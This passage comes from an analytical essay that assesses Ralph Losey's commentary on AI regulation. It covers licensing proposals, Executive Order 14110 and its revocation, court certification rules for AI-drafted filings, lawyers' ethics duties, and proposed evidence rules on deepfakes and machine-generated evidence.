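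His view of the commitments as a starting point has held up better. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people called the commitments a good first step because policymakers could see how possible rules worked in practice before making them law.

### A licence for the product

Losey noticed that the companies had avoided the word "license", which he called a hot button. The controversy dated from May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Casetext, a legal-technology company, published an article claiming that Altman wanted to stop anyone from working with AI without a license. Losey thought this unfair, and he set out his own proposal while explaining what he took Altman to mean.

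Losey based his argument for licensing on "trust but verify". A licence shows customers that somebody able to test the product has passed it. Only finished products would therefore need one, and nobody would need a licence to use AI, do research or build something new. Losey would also limit the requirement to "very advanced new products", which almost everyone agrees carry real dangers. He thought it common sense that "some regulatory body" should test and approve these before release, but admitted that the details would be very hard to settle.

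Altman had asked for more than that. He told the senators that the government might require licensing and testing for the "development and release" of models above some level of capability, and he later suggested an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Casetext exaggerated the proposal, since a threshold of that kind would exempt almost everyone who works with AI. But Losey, who relied partly on Altman's later interviews, understated it by describing a licence that companies would need to sell models but not to develop them.

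He also wrote that "no one wants a new FDA" (the federal agency that approves medicines). Yet his proposal is close to what the FDA does. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the agency has reviewed the evidence and approved it, and Losey wants the same for an advanced model. The FDA's powers are wider, since it reviews every new drug, however modest, and a company needs its permission to try a new drug on people. Perhaps Losey meant only that he did not want a large, slow agency. That would be a reasonable worry, because a standard FDA review takes about ten months, longer than the gap between many AI releases, and a regulator working at that speed would impose the slowdown he opposes.

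In December, Losey (2023) returned to the subject in *Jensen Huang's Life and Company*, endorsing Huang's comparison with aircraft and cars. This did not settle the question, because regulators treat the two very differently. An airliner needs approval before it enters service, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government intervenes afterwards with tests and recalls. Losey's August article calls for something like the aircraft system, though a company in a hurry would much prefer the one for cars.

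The same month, Losey (2023) wrote in *Yann LeCun Will Not Stop Flying to the Sun* "I do not think government regulation is the answer", because he distrusts most governments and most profit-seeking corporations. He was discussing the danger that AI might wipe out humanity, so he could still have wanted licences for ordinary product safety. But the remark contradicts his August article, which ends by calling for regulation to prevent that danger.

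Losey's licence would require approval at release, so it would also miss any model that a company never releases. Laboratories now keep some of their strongest models for internal use, including the one OpenAI used to produce its 722 mathematical manuscripts. A company can use such a model to write software, do research or train its successor, and a hostile government can steal it.

Losey wanted companies to guard unreleased weights against theft, but the licence he wanted would not have covered unreleased models. The voluntary commitment on weights did cover them, so in this respect it went further than his licence. He could extend the licence to powerful models in internal use, but it would then cover research, and he had ruled out licensing research.

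### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden turned some of the promises into legal duties with Executive Order 14110. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies.

The executive order's main demand on companies concerned "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry. The Commerce Department was to collect regular reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), a company had to report its training activities and their security, who held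 the model's weights and how it protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, since a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order's general threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the order's threshold, so the order, like the July commitments, mainly concerned models that did not exist yet.

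The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidelines for red-teaming, and Commerce had to recommend ways to label AI-made content. The Energy Department had to develop tests for nuclear and biological dangers. Other agencies had tasks involving infrastructure, hiring, housing, health care, education and visas for AI specialists.

No title in Losey's own list of articles, which runs to January 2026, mentions Biden's executive order. Two days after Biden signed it, Losey published an analysis of ChatGPT as an appellate judge. Three weeks after the signing, Losey (2023) complained of "fear mongering, go-slow regulators" in *The Insights of Neuroscientist Blake Richards* but did not mention the order. He also does not mention it in his December articles on Huang and LeCun or in his January 2024 conclusion to that series.

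In his article, Richards wanted companies to try voluntary audits by independent agencies first, because he feared that government-imposed testing would damage a young industry. That is nearly the opposite of Losey's August proposal. Losey did not say whether he agreed with Richards on this point, and he explained that a GPT-4 program had drafted much of the article.

The order made parts of three commitments compulsory (red-teaming, sharing information with government and protecting weights), which supports his idea that the commitments were a blueprint. It also applied while a company was still training a model, so it reached systems that his proposed licence would have missed. But it fell short of what he had asked for in August, because it gave no regulator the power to refuse approval and had no rules for plug-ins. Companies sent in the results of their own tests and could release a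 model even if those results were alarming.

### Revocation and the fight over state laws

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The previous September, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule, and the reporting duty lapsed. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments stayed in place. Losey had expected binding law to follow such commitments, but the binding federal rule lasted less than fifteen months.

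States had begun to write their own AI rules, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against them. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, since that takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States that kept those laws could lose some federal broadband funding. He also asked for draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. States kept passing AI laws, including frontier-model laws in New York later that December and in Illinois in 2026.

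None of the titles on Losey's list mentions the revocation, the December order or any state AI law. His July 2025 complaint about overregulation does not show whether he would prefer a single federal rule or separate rules in each state.

Another executive order, in June 2026, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, so it does not create the approval requirement that Losey had called common sense. But that same month the government used export controls, which required no licensing law, to force Fable 5 off the market.

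## Rules for lawyers and courts: certification, bar ethics and fake evidence

Judges and bar associations were already regulating lawyers' use of AI while Washington argued about AI developers. They began because lawyers had filed briefs citing cases that did not exist. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer suing an airline relied on ChatGPT for his research. According to Haub Advocacy Blog's *You Can't Always Believe What You See* (2026), the court spent substantial time looking for the cases before it sanctioned him. Losey was content to leave fake citations to existing rules, but he wanted a new rule for faked evidence.

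### The Fifth Circuit's certificate

A court rule binds everyone who files in that court, and the court normally invites comments before adopting it. A standing order applies only to the cases of the judge who issues it. Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas issued an early one on AI in May 2023. A bar ethics opinion is a professional body's advice on how lawyers' existing duties apply to something new. It is usually advisory, but a lawyer who ignores it risks discipline under the rules it interprets.

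The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, published a proposed rule on AI use on November 22, 2023, but later decided against it, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). Lawyers and people representing themselves would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked and approved all generated text, including citations and legal analysis. The court could have struck the filing and punished the signer if the certificate was materially false.

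eDiscovery Today's *No Generative AI Certification Rule for 5th Circuit* (2024) reported that the comments were largely negative. Many lawyers objected that existing rules already guard against false information in filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). The proposal also had a gap, since a lawyer who prepared a filing without AI could copy a bad citation from an old brief and not have to certify any checking.

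The court dropped the rule in June 2024. It reminded lawyers that they must already check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and added that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence. In *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Decides Not To Adopt Its Proposed Rule*, Losey (2024) called this statement "clever" and wrote "We agree." He and Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, had already used almost the same words as the title of a Florida Bar course. Losey almost certainly thought existing duties were enough, because he recommended as "excellent" an article opposing the proposal, by the retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the professors Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown. But he never says so outright in the post, which mostly reprints the court's texts.

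This view is sound because the existing duty covers mistakes whatever their cause. The court's own notice mistakenly cites a provision on bankruptcy appeals, apparently in place of one on lawyers' misconduct. Losey's post wrongly attributes the decision to the Eleventh Circuit at one point.

But the old duties have not ended the problem. Misuse of AI was among the hottest topics at a meeting of judicial leaders in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Some courts still prefer punishing lawyers to adding new paperwork. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that one division of the federal court in eastern Virginia plans no standing orders on AI but will sanction lawyers for "ghost citations". A certificate might have helped in 2023 by warning lawyers who did not know that chatbots invent cases, but few can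 now claim not to know that.

### Competence and the AI specialist

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model ethics rules that states adapt. Its Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to have the knowledge, skill and preparation that a case reasonably needs. At least 39 states have added an express duty to keep up with technology, according to American Inns of Court's *AI Is Here. Now What?*

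Losey (2024), in *Some Legal Ethics Quandaries on Use of AI, the Duty of Competence*, asked whether a lawyer can meet the duty of competence by delegating work to an AI, much as a trial lawyer brings in a specialist for an appeal. He thought this could work if the lawyer "checks everything the AI does" and the two are competent as a team. The lawyer must also know how to use AI, including which prompts tend to produce invented answers.

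A lawyer who consults an AI on tax because he knows no tax law can confirm that the cases it cites exist, but he will struggle to notice an issue it missed. An AI also can't answer for its advice as a human specialist does. Losey admitted that none of his questions had simple answers.

Losey was more confident that AI would remain a legal specialty for at least 20 or 30 years. When people said it would become as easy as email, he replied that most lawyers still did not use predictive coding, twelve years after a court approved it. But this is better evidence that lawyers are slow to change than that the tool is hard to use, since he said predictive coding had become so easy that it bored him. He also suspected that vendors predicted easy AI for economic reasons, but he had an economic interest in the opposite prediction because his company offered AI services.

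"Dabblers will continue to get sanctioned, specialists will not," he concluded, but expertise offers less protection than that suggests. In a Minnesota lawsuit over a deepfake law, a Stanford expert on technology and deception admitted that GPT-4o had put invented references into his sworn declaration, and the judge excluded the declaration in January 2025.

In January 2024, the Florida Bar issued an ethics opinion that allows lawyers to use generative AI if they protect confidences, check the work and bill fairly. Losey's May article does not mention this opinion. The ABA issued its Formal Opinion 512 on July 29. No title on Losey's list of writings names either opinion, though his June course was meant to cover recent "ethics opinions".

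The ABA's opinion mostly collects existing principles, but American Inns of Court's *When Might a Lawyer—or Client—Be Ethically Required to Use AI?* highlights the opinion's passage about the future. If AI tools become ubiquitous, people may come to expect competent lawyers to use them, and lawyers might then have a duty to do so. Such a duty could do more for Losey's cause than a decade of urging lawyers to try predictive coding.

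### The proposed rule on deepfakes

In his September 2024 articles on evidence, Losey argued that existing rules were not enough. His main concern was deepfakes, convincing AI-made recordings or images that someone passes off as real. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party who offers a recording needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find it genuine.

In an example Grimm gave, a man plays a threatening voicemail and says he recognises the voice of Bill, whom he has known for ten years. Bill has five witnesses who will say he was somewhere he could not have left the message from. Both accounts are plausible, so the jury has to hear the voicemail to decide between them, and jurors will have heard it even if they conclude that it is fake. Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, cited research in which people watched a doctored video of a card game.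 She said about half would then swear that they had seen a player cheat.

Grimm and Grossman proposed a new Rule 901(c) to deal with this. The party challenging an item of evidence would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that someone had used AI to fabricate or alter it. The judge would then have to keep it from the jury unless the party offering it showed that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger. In *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, Losey (2024) wanted the rule adopted as soon as possible. He was not neutral, since Grimm had written the foreword to one of his books.

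The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal courts, had turned down the first version in April 2024 on the advice of its reporter, Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham. Capra wanted to wait until courts were dealing with deepfakes regularly. He pointed out that judges had coped with emails and other digital evidence under the old rules, and he hoped watermarks would help. He also thought the balancing test was confused, because a judge cannot weigh what a recording proves without knowing whether it is genuine, and if it is genuine, the supposed prejudice disappears.

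Losey answered that "in times of crisis inaction is usually reckless, not cautious". He thought video affects jurors far more than a forged document does. He also attacked Capra's evidence that people were exaggerating the danger, which included a 2019 magazine article and a video-forensics vendor's assurances. Capra's own memorandum described an arms race between makers and detectors of fakes. This was Losey's best point, but he missed an error in a passage he quoted, and correcting it would have helped his case. Capra had defended delay partly by saying that the EU "just recently scrapped" its AI regulations, when the European Parliament had approved the AI Act that March.

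Losey was less fair to Capra's criticism of the balancing test. He replied that authenticity is often a matter of degree, and that if it is a close question and the recording could decide the case, the judge should exclude the recording. But a judge following that approach could exclude a genuine recording because it matters so much. If a woman recorded her employer threatening her, and his friend said he was elsewhere that day, she might lose her only proof unless she could corroborate the recording.

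The revised proposal, which Losey preferred, increased this risk. The first version required the challenger to show that fabrication was more likely than not, whereas the second required only that a jury could reasonably find it. Losey called the changes "minor", but they made it considerably easier to cast doubt on real evidence. He and Grossman called this danger the "liar's dividend", because once everyone knows about deepfakes, a liar can dismiss a real recording as fake.

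Losey also liked a proposal by Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, to let the judge alone decide whether a recording is authentic. Patrick Schiltz, the judge who then chaired the committee, asked why he would be any better at that than a juror. Losey had "no question" that judges were far better qualified. A 2026 paper by Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier gives reason to doubt that. They argue that the rules rest on an unstated premise that judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Grimm's better answer to Schiltz was that a judge can hold a hearing and listen to experts before the jury sees anything.

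### From the "WARNING" to late 2026

The committee met again on November 8, 2024. A month later, Losey (2024) predicted in *WARNING* that it would do "little or nothing" about deepfakes. He wrote that its members thought the problem was fake, and posted a deepfake of himself discussing them. But Capra wrote in a report, quoted by Gizmodo, that deepfakes "may present a true watershed moment" and that a rule might be necessary.

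Six months later the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) did recommend publishing an AI rule for comment, but for a different problem. Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a facial-recognition match presented by a witness who only ran the software. The rule would require such output to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony.

The proposal drew more than 70 comments. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, called it too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee redrafted it so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, then held it back for further study. Any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

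The committee has drafted its own Rule 901(c) on deepfakes but is keeping it in reserve. A party challenging an item would need enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated it. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. This draft is better than the version Losey supported because it lets a party who can prove that a recording is genuine use it, however damaging it is. The draft takes its definition of generative AI from Biden's revoked executive order.

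In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) said a deepfake amendment was "not warranted" for now because courts had seen few examples. It relied partly on a survey of federal judges. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that, of the 931 judges who replied, fifteen said a litigant had challenged a photograph or recording as a deepfake, and most of those fifteen had seen it once.

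That is about 1.6%, but the survey could count only the fakes that somebody questioned. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that became the basis for a federal indictment. The government later had the case dismissed. The fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction, and nobody has established whether he used AI.

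Experts spoke to the committee in Boston on October 15, 2026. One of them, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, did not expect that any scientific method would be able to detect AI-made images. Her view supports Losey's doubts about Capra's faith in detection. The committee still has not approved the draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. As of December 2026, neither rule is in force.

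The committee wants its reserve rule to be ready "without delay" if deepfakes become common, but it has not published the rule for comment, and the remaining approvals normally take years. Losey's argument for starting early is strongest here. The committee could publish the draft now, collect objections and still decide not to adopt it.

### Why fake evidence needs a rule more than fake citations do

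Whether the existing rules work when everyone follows them matters more than how often a problem occurs. If frequency decided the matter, Losey would have his priorities backwards, because courts have seen far more invented citations than proven deepfakes.

Existing rules work for fake citations. The lawyer must check each case before signing, and an opponent or law clerk who doubts one can look it up in minutes. The court then knows whom to punish. A lawyer who files a fake citation has already broken the promise made by signing, and a certificate adds a second promise. With a deepfake, the trial can go wrong even if everyone obeys the rules. An honest client may hand over a video that fooled her, her lawyer may find nothing suspicious in it, and the judge may correctly apply Rule 901's low standard and let the jury see it.

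Losey does not draw this distinction. He relies more on the urgency of the times, and his articles discuss election propaganda and a "collapse of truth and honesty". An evidence rule can do little about either. The narrower procedural argument is enough to justify a rule, though not necessarily the one he supported.

### A risk officer and a cross-examination

Losey also recommends safeguards that need no new law. One is the AI risk-mitigation officer, a role he promoted in July 2025, who would find and reduce the dangers of an organisation's AI. In a law firm, the officer could require someone to open every cited case in a legal database before a brief is filed. That would help only if the officer had the authority to delay a partner's filing. Sole practitioners would have to do the job themselves.

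His other safeguard is questioning the AI. He wrote in 2024 that he routinely cross-examined AI systems on their opinions and sources, and in a December 2025 article he called this technique "the Lawyer's Cure for Hallucinations". The evidence committee takes nearly the opposite view in its draft note on Rule 707, where it treats the inability to cross-examine AI as a reason for caution, since the other side cannot put a program under oath in front of a jury.

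Both can be right, because Losey is describing how a lawyer prepares and the committee is describing a trial. Follow-up questions can expose a weak argument or a missing source, but calling them a "cure" is an overstatement. When the lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether one of his cases was real, it said yes. After questioning a chatbot, a lawyer still has to read the case somewhere else.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

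Losey has warned since 2017 that regulation could burden useful technology. In his own field, a federal court in California recently declined to add to that burden. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn Premium subscribers sued the company. LinkedIn narrowed its documents with agreed search terms, then used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, to pick out the ones it had to hand over. The plaintiffs wanted to stop LinkedIn from narrowing the documents before using the tool, and they asked for more figures on the AI's performance.

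According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal E-Discovery* (2026), the court refused both requests. It applied the ordinary tests of relevance and proportionality and gave the AI no special scrutiny. A party can generally choose its own reasonable method, and an opponent who wants to investigate that method needs concrete proof of a specific deficiency.

This is again the Fifth Circuit's approach, under which the old duties apply whatever tool the lawyer uses. It should encourage firms to try AI review, as Losey has long wanted. It fits less well with "trust but verify", because the plaintiffs would be entitled to the figures if they found a deficiency, but they may need the figures to find it. In *Da Silva Moore*, the case Losey worked on, the defendant offered to show its opponents the non-privileged documents it used to train the software, and the judge said this openness made predictive coding easier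 to approve.
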